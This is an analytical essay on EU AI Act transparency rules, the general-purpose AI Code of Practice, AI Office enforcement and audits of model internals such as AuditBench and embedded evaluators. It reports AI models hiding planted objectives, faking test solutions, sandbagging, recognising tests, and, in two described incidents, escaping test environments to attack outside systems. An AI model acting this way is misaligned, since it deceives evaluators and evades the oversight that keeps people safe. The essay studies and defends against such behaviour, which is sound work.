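There is a good case that user tests are enough for the law. Articles 13 and 14 are about people interpreting the output and acting on it, and a test with loan officers measures this directly. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues similarly argue that interpretability in general "should be defined by user behavior", not by what seems intuitive to the model's builder. On this view, an officer who reads scores correctly and rejects the wrong ones understands the system well enough, whatever happens inside it. User tests also work for any type of model, so they would not become outdated when providers adopt a new one.

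The main weakness of user tests is that they cover only the errors the tester thought to include. If a system takes five points off applicants from certain neighbourhoods, each score may look plausible, and no officer could notice the pattern from single cases. Defenders of user tests can reply that the Act's rules on data and accuracy should deal with this problem, and that an assessor could detect it without any explanation by changing the postcode in test applications. That reply seems right for most high-risk systems, because an assessor can test their behaviour thousands of times.

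A user test works less well when the product displays reasons. If the product displays "four missed payments" but the real reason was the postcode, an officer who believes the display has misinterpreted the output, even if they would pass the test. The bank may also repeat the false reason to an applicant who asks for an explanation under Article 86. A transparency standard should therefore require a user test for every system and a faithfulness test for every system that gives reasons. A provider could still offer a well-documented score without reasons. The TS 6254 guidance that allows an explanation to favour comprehension over faithfulness would then need a limit.

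Neither test requires anyone to identify the system's internal mechanism. This omission matters when behaviour in a test is poor evidence of behaviour afterwards. For example, a frontier model, unlike a credit-scoring formula, might detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

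## What applies to general-purpose models, for which no harmonised standard exists?

JTC 21's drafts cover high-risk systems, not frontier models as such. A language model inside a CV tool is subject to its own duties under Articles 53 and 55, because the AI Act treats the model and the tool as separate objects, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* explains.

The Act allows harmonised standards for those duties too, with the same presumption of conformity, but as of October 2026 the European Commission had not requested any. There was no public sign of a request by early December. The Commission cited the first AI Act standard about 41 months after its first request. At that pace, a request in January 2027 would lead to a citation in mid-2030.

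### What Articles 53 and 55 require

Article 53 applies to nearly every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform the companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The first two duties do not apply to open-source models unless they pose systemic risk.

Systemic risk means the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, for example through cyberattacks or a loss of human control. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can designate other models based on criteria such as test results, number of users and access to tools. Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft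 and attack.

The evaluations must follow "standardised protocols and tools" that reflect the state of the art, but the Commission has not asked any European standards body to write such protocols. Articles 53 and 55 also have no equivalent of Article 13's duty to let deployers interpret the output. Companies that build on a model must receive enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations, but they can understand these without knowing anything about how the model works internally.

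### What can stand in for a standard

| Instrument | Legal effect | Status for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | Presumption of conformity once cited | Not requested |
| Common specifications | Presumption of conformity | None |
| Code of practice | Helps to show compliance, without a presumption | Published in July 2025 and endorsed by the Commission |
| Guidelines | Explain how the Commission reads the law, but do not bind the courts | Adopted in July 2025 |

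Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission writes itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 41*, a model that meets them gains a presumption of conformity. In the article's original wording, reproduced by activeMind.legal, the Commission can adopt them only after asking a standards body for a harmonised standard. It has not requested one for general-purpose models, so it cannot use common specifications to fill the gap.

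That may change, because in October 2026 the Commission proposed to clarify when it can use common specifications and to allow wider use of technical specifications from outside the European standards bodies. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the proposal would also cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four.

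DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) dates the guidelines to 18 July 2025. The guidelines deal mainly with who has to comply and do not set a test for transparency.

That leaves the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as the main substitute. A provider that does not sign it must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. When the Commission fines a signatory, it can take the commitments made under the Code into account. In 2025 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

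### The Model Documentation Form

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter includes a form with fixed fields for the information Article 53 requires.

| Part of the form | Main fields |
|---|---|
| General information | Provider, model name, proof of authenticity, release dates, other models it depends on |
| Model properties | Architecture, design specifications, types of input and output, number of parameters |
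| Distribution | Channels and licences |
| Use | Acceptable use policy, intended uses, suitable types of system, means of integration, required hardware and software |
| Training process | Design specifications and the reasons for key decisions |
| Data | Type, origin, selection, amount, main characteristics, curation, checks for unsuitable sources and for bias |
| Computing | Training time, amount of computation, method of measurement |
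| Energy | Energy used in training, computation needed to run the model, methods of measurement |

The form also specifies who receives each item. Some items go to the companies that build on the model, while others go only to the AI Office or national authorities, and only on request.

An inspector can check that a field has been filled in much more easily than that the entry is true. If a developer reports that training took 9 × 10²⁴ calculations, just under the threshold for systemic risk, the AI Office would need training records or an independent estimate to check the figure. In an open letter described by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, three civil society groups ask the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about computation and evaluation results. They argue that the most demanding duties currently depend on what providers declare about themselves.

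The form covers a model's architecture and parameters, but like ISO/IEC 12792 it calls for a description of the model's internals, not an explanation of how the model computes an answer.

### Model reports and external evaluators

The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Before releasing one, the provider must send the AI Office a Model Report that covers:

- how the model works in outline, and how the provider intends it to behave
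- why the provider considers the remaining risks acceptable, and what would make that reasoning fail
- the risk assessment, the evaluation results and the safety measures
- any reports by independent external evaluators

For each relevant evaluation, the provider must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. If a provider reports that its model failed 95% of a set of hacking tasks, the samples might show that it failed because it couldn't find a file it needed. The 5% success rate would then be a poor measure of the model's hacking skills. Five samples are too few to estimate how common such problems are, but the AI Office can ask for more.

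The provider must also have independent external evaluators test the model, unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process, or the provider searched early enough and found nobody qualified. The second exception could become a loophole if "qualified" has no agreed meaning. The AI Office is therefore developing a system for scoring evaluators' expertise and independence, which it presented to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes the proposal as its current view, which may change. The AI Office will also hold a workshop in January 2027 on evaluators who work inside laboratories, according to the Commission's *Call for participants*.

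### What the Code asks about model internals

The commitment that deals most directly with a model's internal workings is in an appendix on evaluation teams. Where appropriate, these teams must have access to the model's activations (the numbers inside it as it processes an input), its gradients (which show how small changes would affect the result) and the raw scores from which it chooses each word. They should also be able to test the version with the fewest safety measures. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations.

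This is partial white-box access, which could help evaluators meet the Code's requirement to reduce the risk that a model deceives them, for example by deliberately doing badly on a test. A model that recognises a test may behave perfectly in it, but its activations could reveal something that its answers do not.

The Code requires access to a model's internals but not a finding, so an evaluation team could receive the activations, learn nothing from them and still fulfil the commitment. The phrase "where appropriate" also lets the provider argue that ordinary tests were enough. A compulsory finding would probably be premature because measures of internal mechanisms are still so unreliable. A requirement to report what the team tried and whether it worked would be easier to justify.

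The Code also gives transparency into a model's written reasoning as an example of an emerging safety measure. This is a weaker form of access, because the written reasoning can omit factors that influenced the answer.

The table sorts the Code's commitments into the four kinds of requirement. The first row comes from the transparency chapter, and the numbered rows from the safety and security chapter.

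| Commitment | Kind of requirement | Who sets the pass mark? |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the Model Documentation Form | Document | The form sets the fields |
| 1: Write a safety and security framework | Document | No numerical pass mark |
| 2 and 3: Identify and analyse systemic risks | Process | No numerical pass mark |
| 4: Decide whether the risks are acceptable | Process | The provider |
| 5 and 6: Put safety and security measures in place | Function | Mostly the provider |
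| 7: Send a Model Report | Document | The Code sets the contents |
| 8: Allocate responsibility for risks | Process | No numerical pass mark |
| 9: Report serious incidents | Process | The Code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for first reports |
| 10: Keep records and publish summaries | Document | The Code sets the contents |

Even a process requirement can need a lot of interpretation. Commitment 8 divides risk responsibilities into risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a report on how to interpret this commitment, with a detailed checklist for providers.

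Commitment 4 could come closest to a result requirement. The provider must define measurable risk tiers, based on what the model can do, and decide in advance which of them are acceptable. One provider might rule out any model that can break into a small, poorly defended network, while another might rule out only those that can break into a large, well-protected one. Both limits are measurable, but the second provider could release a far more dangerous model. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 has the same weakness, since it requires a verifiable limit but lets the provider choose it.

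This approach has a reasonable defence. Nobody has settled how capable a model can safely be, and if the Commission had fixed a limit in July 2025, it would probably look outdated by now. Providers must also keep up with the state of the art, so an unusually lax tier could be challenged. But it would be much easier to challenge if all providers had to report results on some of the same tests.

### The AI Office's powers

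The AI Office can enforce these duties on the Commission's behalf. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes two powers that build on each other: the office can demand documents and information under Article 91, and it can evaluate the model directly under Article 92.

According to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance when the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. For systemic risks, the office doesn't have to exhaust documentary checks first, whereas notified bodies can see a high-risk system's parameters only as a last resort.

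The office can appoint independent experts and request access through an API (an interface for sending the model inputs and receiving outputs) or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This wording seems broad enough to include the model's weights, without which source code reveals little. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reported that a draft of the procedural rules explicitly covered model weights and hosting infrastructure. The European Commission has since adopted an implementing regulation on these evaluations.

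The law may therefore give the AI Office better access to a frontier model's internals than any authority has to a high-risk system's. But the law doesn't specify what the office should look for, or what result would count as a breach. The office also has limited capacity, with 36 staff in its evaluation unit in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

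### How the office has used its powers

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

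Two incidents soon made the work more urgent. That summer, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. In September a Commission spokesperson said the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

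By mid-October the office had asked both companies about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. It had found their voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. In November, as Uuk recounts, the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. That question is directly relevant to interpretability, but a written answer would again be the provider's own account.

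*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that formal investigations may follow in December or January. A fine could reach 3% of annual sales. The Commission told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" so far and was assessing the replies. No evaluation under Article 92 is on public record, so it is still unclear how deeply the AI Office would want to examine a model.

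The companies may have a legal defence, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment. The Commission's guidelines support that view, since under them a model's life cycle begins with its main training run, and signatories of the Code have promised to assess risks during development as well as at release. But neither the guidelines nor the Code can override an exemption in the Act. If the exemption covers these tests, the AI Office might have no right to examine a model that a company uses only internally, however capable it is.

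### Why marking AI-generated content is easier to test

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 generally had until 2 December to comply. This duty has its own voluntary code, and more than 180 organisations were on its first list of signatories, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

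The Act requires the marking technology to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The first draft of the code, from December 2025, called for signed metadata (information attached to a file) combined with an invisible watermark in the content itself, as well as free detection tools with low error rates.

Those rates are straightforward to measure:

miss rate = marked files that the detector misses / all marked files

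false-alarm rate = unmarked files that the detector flags / all unmarked files

Suppose a laboratory generates 1,000 images with a provider's system and collects 1,000 ordinary photographs. The detector finds the mark in 970 of the generated images and wrongly flags four of the photographs, so its miss rate is 3% and its false-alarm rate is 0.4% (95% interval about 0.2% to 1.0%). The laboratory can then crop and compress the generated images and repeat the test. If the detector now finds the mark in only 880 of them, the miss rate has risen to 12%, which directly measures the mark's robustness to those edits.

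A standard needs both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, because a detector that flags everything would never miss a mark. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would wrongly label 4,000 of every million genuine photographs.

This duty is easier to test than interpretability because the laboratory made the marked images itself, so it knows the right answers and can count every mistake. Researchers looking for the mechanism behind a language model's answer usually have no known right answer to check against. Tests of user understanding do, but they need people, who are expensive to recruit and differ in experience. A computer can check another 10,000 images at almost no cost, and a second laboratory can repeat the test with the same files and edits.

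A short text has few places to hide a watermark, and paraphrasing may remove it. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer may be able to switch the marking off. Tests can measure some of these weaknesses, but people still have to decide how many missed marks are acceptable.

Under the words "as far as this is technically feasible", a provider whose detector misses 12% of cropped images could argue that nobody can do better. An authority could check this by running the same images through competitors' products.

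## What have audits of model internals shown so far?

Auditors have used a model's internals to uncover hidden behaviour that researchers planted in it. But in a comparison across 56 models, tools that did not use internals uncovered more. Nearly all this evidence comes from models that researchers trained to misbehave, because otherwise no one knows what an audit should find. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside assessors work inside the companies, under conditions that limit what the assessors can see or publish.

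### What an auditor can examine

A tester with ordinary access sends a model text and reads the reply. An auditor with deeper access could also examine:

- the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training
- the activations it computes for each input
- the training data
- the training records, such as checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different stages), the scores it earned and warnings from monitoring systems

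Suppose a model praises every business plan its users show it. Its activations might reveal whether it represents a plan as bad before praising it. An auditor who knows nothing about how the model works internally can still check the training records, which might show that the habit began when the company started rewarding replies that users liked.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

A probe is a small classifier that reads the activations. To build one for flattery, an auditor could record the activations during 500 flattering replies and 500 frank ones, then fit a formula that tells them apart:

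probability of flattery = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are the fitted numbers, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A probe takes little compute to run on every reply, but the auditor needs to know what to look for and have examples of it. The probe may also have learned to detect something that merely accompanies flattery, such as exclamation marks.

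Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, need no such examples, so they can point to possible problems the auditor had not thought of. But someone still has to work out what each feature represents, and different measures of how well these tools work often give conflicting results.

Probes and autoencoders only read the activations. Steering changes them, so the auditor can see what effect they have. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, computed one steering vector from the difference between a model's activations in honest and dishonest responses. If *v* is such a vector and *α* sets the strength, steering replaces the activations *h* with:

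*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Ablation removes a feature instead. If *u* is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1, the auditor subtracts the part of *h* that lies along it:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *u*)*u*

If a model's response to a bad business plan changes from praise to criticism when the auditor ablates the supposed flattery feature, that feature probably contributed to the praise. The auditor should also ablate random directions for comparison, because any large change to the activations can disturb a model's behaviour.

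### Four teams and a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues ran an audit as a game. They gave a language model a hidden objective, reward hacking, and trained it to conceal it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the teams found it.

The result shows that people can uncover an objective a model has learned to hide, but four teams are too few to estimate precisely how often they would succeed. Even if the teams had been interchangeable, three successes out of four would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 95%.

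The count also doesn't show how much interpretability tools contributed compared with other access, such as reading the training data. Measuring this would take many audits of the same model, with one tool added or removed each time. Human teams are poorly suited to this because they can't search for a model's objective again once they know it. Researchers have begun to use AI agents as auditors because an agent can start each audit with no memory of the last one.

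### AuditBench: detection rates by tool

Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with downloadable weights. One version subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, another invents citations about AI safety, and a third gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder method showed the models only good examples of concealment, and the stronger one also penalised confessions. Combining 14 behaviours with two planting methods and two concealment methods gave 56 models.

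The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 audits per tool.

| Extra tool | Uses activations? | Audits that succeeded |
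|---|---|---|
| Text completion, with a second AI model writing the prompts | No | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, with the same help | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with the same help | No | 51.6% |
| None | No | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without help | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues raw text instead of answering a question. In user persona sampling, the target writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the auditor writes the start of the target's reply and the target has to continue from there. The second AI model made a large difference because the agent used the tools badly without it. In two thirds of the audits that offered unaided text completion, the agent never tried the tool.

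These three tools count as black-box because they don't involve the model's activations, but an auditor can use them only if the developer allows control over the raw text that goes into the model. Much of the benefit in this experiment therefore came from access that is deeper than a customer's but much more limited than access to the weights.

### When did the internal tools help?

The five tools that used activations helped only with the easiest targets. The table compares their average success rate with that of the agent that could only chat.

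| How the model learned the behaviour | Concealment training | Effect of the internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Demonstrations | Milder | Less than one percentage point |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points worse |
| Demonstrations | Stronger | 3.8 points worse |

The individual cases are more encouraging. One model was sceptical of AI regulation only when it discussed specific laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 audits by chatting with the model and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which drew its attention to features related to regulation and criticism of government. It succeeded in 14 audits with an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe activations in words, but in 15 with each of two of the black-box tools.

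None of the tools for inspecting model internals helped the auditing agent with the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers. User persona sampling helped because the model wrote messages in the voice of users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff from different companies, and succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 audits on the models with milder concealment training.

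Sometimes the autoencoder produced a good clue and the agent missed it. For example, one model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A better agent might have identified the behaviour from the same evidence, so the poor results partly reflect the limits of Claude Haiku 4.5. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the support built around a tool matters as much as the tool, though this may change as agents become more capable.

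Honesty steering had a more serious problem. The steered models often produced false confessions of misalignment, and the agent wasted time investigating them. In a real audit, such a confession could lead to an unfounded accusation.

AuditBench can't show how common false alarms would be, because all its models have a planted behaviour. An agent can also make ten guesses, get nine wrong and still succeed. To measure false alarms, researchers would have to include models with no planted behaviour and let the auditor answer "nothing found".

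The models may also be too easy to audit. Narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model's internals, whereas unwanted behaviour that emerges from ordinary training could be more diffuse. If so, the internal tools could do even worse on a real frontier model. But all the main results come from one base model, and nobody knows which way of planting a behaviour best resembles the real problem, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of target.

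### Does the training data matter more than the tools?

AuditBench provides indirect evidence from text completion with help, which succeeded in 86.6% of audits of the models that had learned from documents and had the milder concealment training. It was much less effective on models that had learned from demonstrations. This is probably because a model trained on documents tends to produce similar documents when it continues raw text, so the auditor was in effect recovering some of the training data.

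The 40,000 documents describe the behaviour openly, so an auditor who could read them would hardly have needed the tool. Where a developer has the training data, giving it to auditors may help them more than any interpretability method now available. But a frontier model's training data is far too large for anyone to read in full, and it may not describe the problem. For example, if a model learned to flatter because flattering replies earned higher scores, an auditor would need the training records to see this.

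Access to earlier checkpoints could also help auditors. In other work that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after extra training and inferred the subject of that training much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. Auditors would need access to the activations of both versions to use this method.

### Is black-box access enough?

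Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that it is not. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, cites their paper in Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), which criticises the practice of testing only the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research gives three reasons:

- A model can cause serious harm inside the company long before its release.
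- Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model.
- A model may recognise that it is being tested.

The first two reasons support earlier access and access to records and staff, but not necessarily access to activations. Apollo Research argues, for example, that tests of the final version could not have caught the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

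The third reason is the best argument for looking inside a model, because more tests of the same kind would not reveal the problem. An auditor could look for a feature that represents "this is a test", ablate it, and see whether the model starts to misbehave. AuditBench does not show whether this would work, because its models had learned not to confess, rather than to behave well whenever they detect a test. In a separate experiment that Sheshadri and colleagues describe, auditors with only black-box access could not identify models that deliberately underperformed.

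Some interpretability researchers have lowered their ambitions while continuing this kind of work. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda explains why his team now judges its methods by whether they help with testable tasks related to the safety of current models. He was influenced partly by Anthropic's study of how Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises evaluations. Under this approach, an auditor only has to find something in the internals that changes the audit's conclusion, without explaining the whole mechanism.

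Developers object to deeper access mainly because of security and trade secrets. A thief who obtained the weights could run the model without its safeguards. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-related information could help malicious actors, and that other information, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive.

The security objection is a good reason not to send the weights to every auditor, but a weaker reason to refuse all access, because auditors can work on the developer's own computers. The trade-secret objection is harder to answer, because even if secure offices prevent theft, the public still can't check a conclusion when the evidence for it has to stay confidential.

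### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. The journalist Сизов (2026) describes the terms of METR's access in the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues, and compares the researchers to the inspectors regulators place inside the largest banks.

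Anthropic gave up the right to veto METR's reports, but it can still require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, including customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. The architecture category would matter most in an audit of internals, because it can be hard to explain how a model computes something without describing how it is built.

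The first major report under Anthropic's new approach, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was about the speed of research rather than model internals, but it shows how redaction works in practice. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. However, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes the redaction more serious because outside experts can't check whether they would have interpreted the evidence the same way.

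An earlier exercise went more smoothly. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The two exercises addressed different questions, so they are not directly comparable. But deeper access will often produce more evidence that a company wants to keep secret, which may leave outsiders with less to check.

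A British parliamentary committee has already run into this problem. Its chair asked Anthropic for the unredacted report on research speed. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the redacted information was "highly commercially sensitive", but acknowledged that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. That request is reasonable because Anthropic's objection is about competitors, who would not receive a confidential copy. The copy could leak, but Anthropic accepts a similar risk with METR's staff.

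### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI used to have more control over what its assessors published. Under the terms in its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), assessors needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing, and the outputs of unreleased models were confidential. OpenAI did give some assessors access to early checkpoints, to models with fewer safeguards and to the models' written reasoning.

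OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names four organisations that will work inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the plans for three of them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | Question | Main access |
|---|---|---|
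| Apollo Research | Do models try to undermine their developers' control, and would anyone notice? | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, some researchers |
| METR | Did the model misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in ways that existing tests missed? | Checkpoints from that run, transcripts, monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | A handful of models, their raw written reasoning, selected tests, transcripts |
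| Goodfire | What do the model's internals reveal about problems in training? | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's own platform |

Goodfire's work is the closest to an audit of internals, but it is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to make the models safer. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than independent assessment, although he also mentions a report that Goodfire turned down an offer worth more than $5 billion to join OpenAI. The work could well improve the models, but it would be weaker evidence for an outsider, since a company that helps a developer fix its training is partly assessing its own advice.

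The published terms differ in what the company can keep out of a report.

| Arrangement | What the company can remove or restrict | What the assessor can disclose about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic can require redactions in narrow, agreed categories | Whether it considers the redactions justified |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions |
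| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most restrictive of these terms. If Transluce found that such a model deceived its testers, the public might not hear of it, even though Apollo Research considers internal use one of the main dangers. However, Transluce will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and publicly report which access requests OpenAI refused. It accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace.

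OpenAI can also affect when findings appear. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's September principles for outside assessors included time to fix problems before publication. Its November announcement accordingly provides for "responsible disclosure periods". A delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but it is harder to justify when a released model misleads its users, because they could protect themselves if they knew.

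Access to staff is another point of dispute. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work within OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. The team can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages, and that interviews with employees help assessors find their blind spots.

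Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time, and that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations. Transluce will document the terms it worked under using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for describing such conditions.

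## Which parts of the European standards system could be used to audit frontier models?

European standards could give audits of model internals precise wording, complete records and a way to test the auditors, but not yet a pass mark for the models. The people who write the first standards for assessors inside AI companies will have to decide which parts to borrow.

### Wording, records and reassessment

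Annex ZA, the table that links a standard's clauses to legal provisions, would work well for frontier audits. It could link a clause on reading a model's activations to Article 55, which requires providers to evaluate models with systemic risk. The table would also show that no article requires anyone to understand how a model computes its answers, because a clause demanding this would have nothing to link to. Bisconti and Galisai call the mapping "a contract with the presumption of conformity" and warn that vague mapping makes litigation more likely.

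An audit standard could use the fixed meanings of "shall" and "should" unchanged. The Code of Practice gives evaluation teams access to activations only "where appropriate". A standard could instead include a clause such as this invented one: "The auditor shall ablate the suspected feature and 20 random directions, and shall report the effect of each." Different auditors would then run the same test, and readers could see whether ablating the suspected feature had a larger effect than ablating the random directions. The task also has to be specific. Almost any auditor could satisfy "The auditor shall investigate the model's internals", even though the clause is binding.

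Required records would carry over too, with some additions for internals:

- a fingerprint of the weights, which identifies the version the auditor examined
- the layers, inputs and tool settings the auditor used
- every attempt, including those that found nothing
- the behaviours the auditor did not look for

The fingerprint matters because a developer runs many models at once. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an audit can accurately describe a company's best-behaved model and miss a riskier one elsewhere in the company. The last item adapts Bisconti and Galisai's proposal that providers publish which functions their tests cover and which interactions they have not yet tested.

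The AI Act's rule on reassessment after a substantial modification would suit frontier models if more kinds of change triggered it, since even relaxing a filter or adding a tool can change the risk. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit finding state the conditions under which it holds, and lapse automatically when those conditions change. For audits that examine a model's internals, the trigger should depend on what changed. Retraining alters the weights, so a probe fitted to the old version may stop working and the auditor should test it again. Adding a tool doesn't change the weights, but it means the model can do more damage if the probe misses something.

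### Accredited laboratories

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for testing laboratories. To gain accreditation, a laboratory has to show a national accreditation body that it is impartial, employs competent staff, validates the methods it develops and knows how uncertain its results are. Accreditation covers particular tests, so a laboratory accredited to measure lead in drinking water cannot claim accreditation for measuring bacteria.

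Much of this would suit auditors of frontier models. The standard covers work at sites outside the laboratory's control, and these auditors will often have to work on the developer's computers. A laboratory could probably gain accreditation for measuring how often a detector misses watermarks, because it knows the right answers. Accreditation for finding hidden objectives would be harder, because the laboratory would have to show that its method works, and nobody knows what it should find in a real frontier model.

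ISO/IEC 17043 covers organisations that compare laboratories' results. In a typical comparison, the organiser adds a known amount of lead to a batch of water, sends a bottle to each of 30 laboratories and checks which ones measured the lead correctly. ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to compare their results with those of other laboratories where possible and appropriate. AI models are better samples than water in one respect, because every laboratory can receive an exact copy.

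The organiser still needs models whose faults it knows in advance. The obvious way to get them is to plant the faults.

### Planted faults as reference samples

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence services, ran a programme called TrojAI to find trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger in the input sets off. For example, a model might classify traffic signs correctly until someone sticks a red shape on one. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the programme's testers created 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans.

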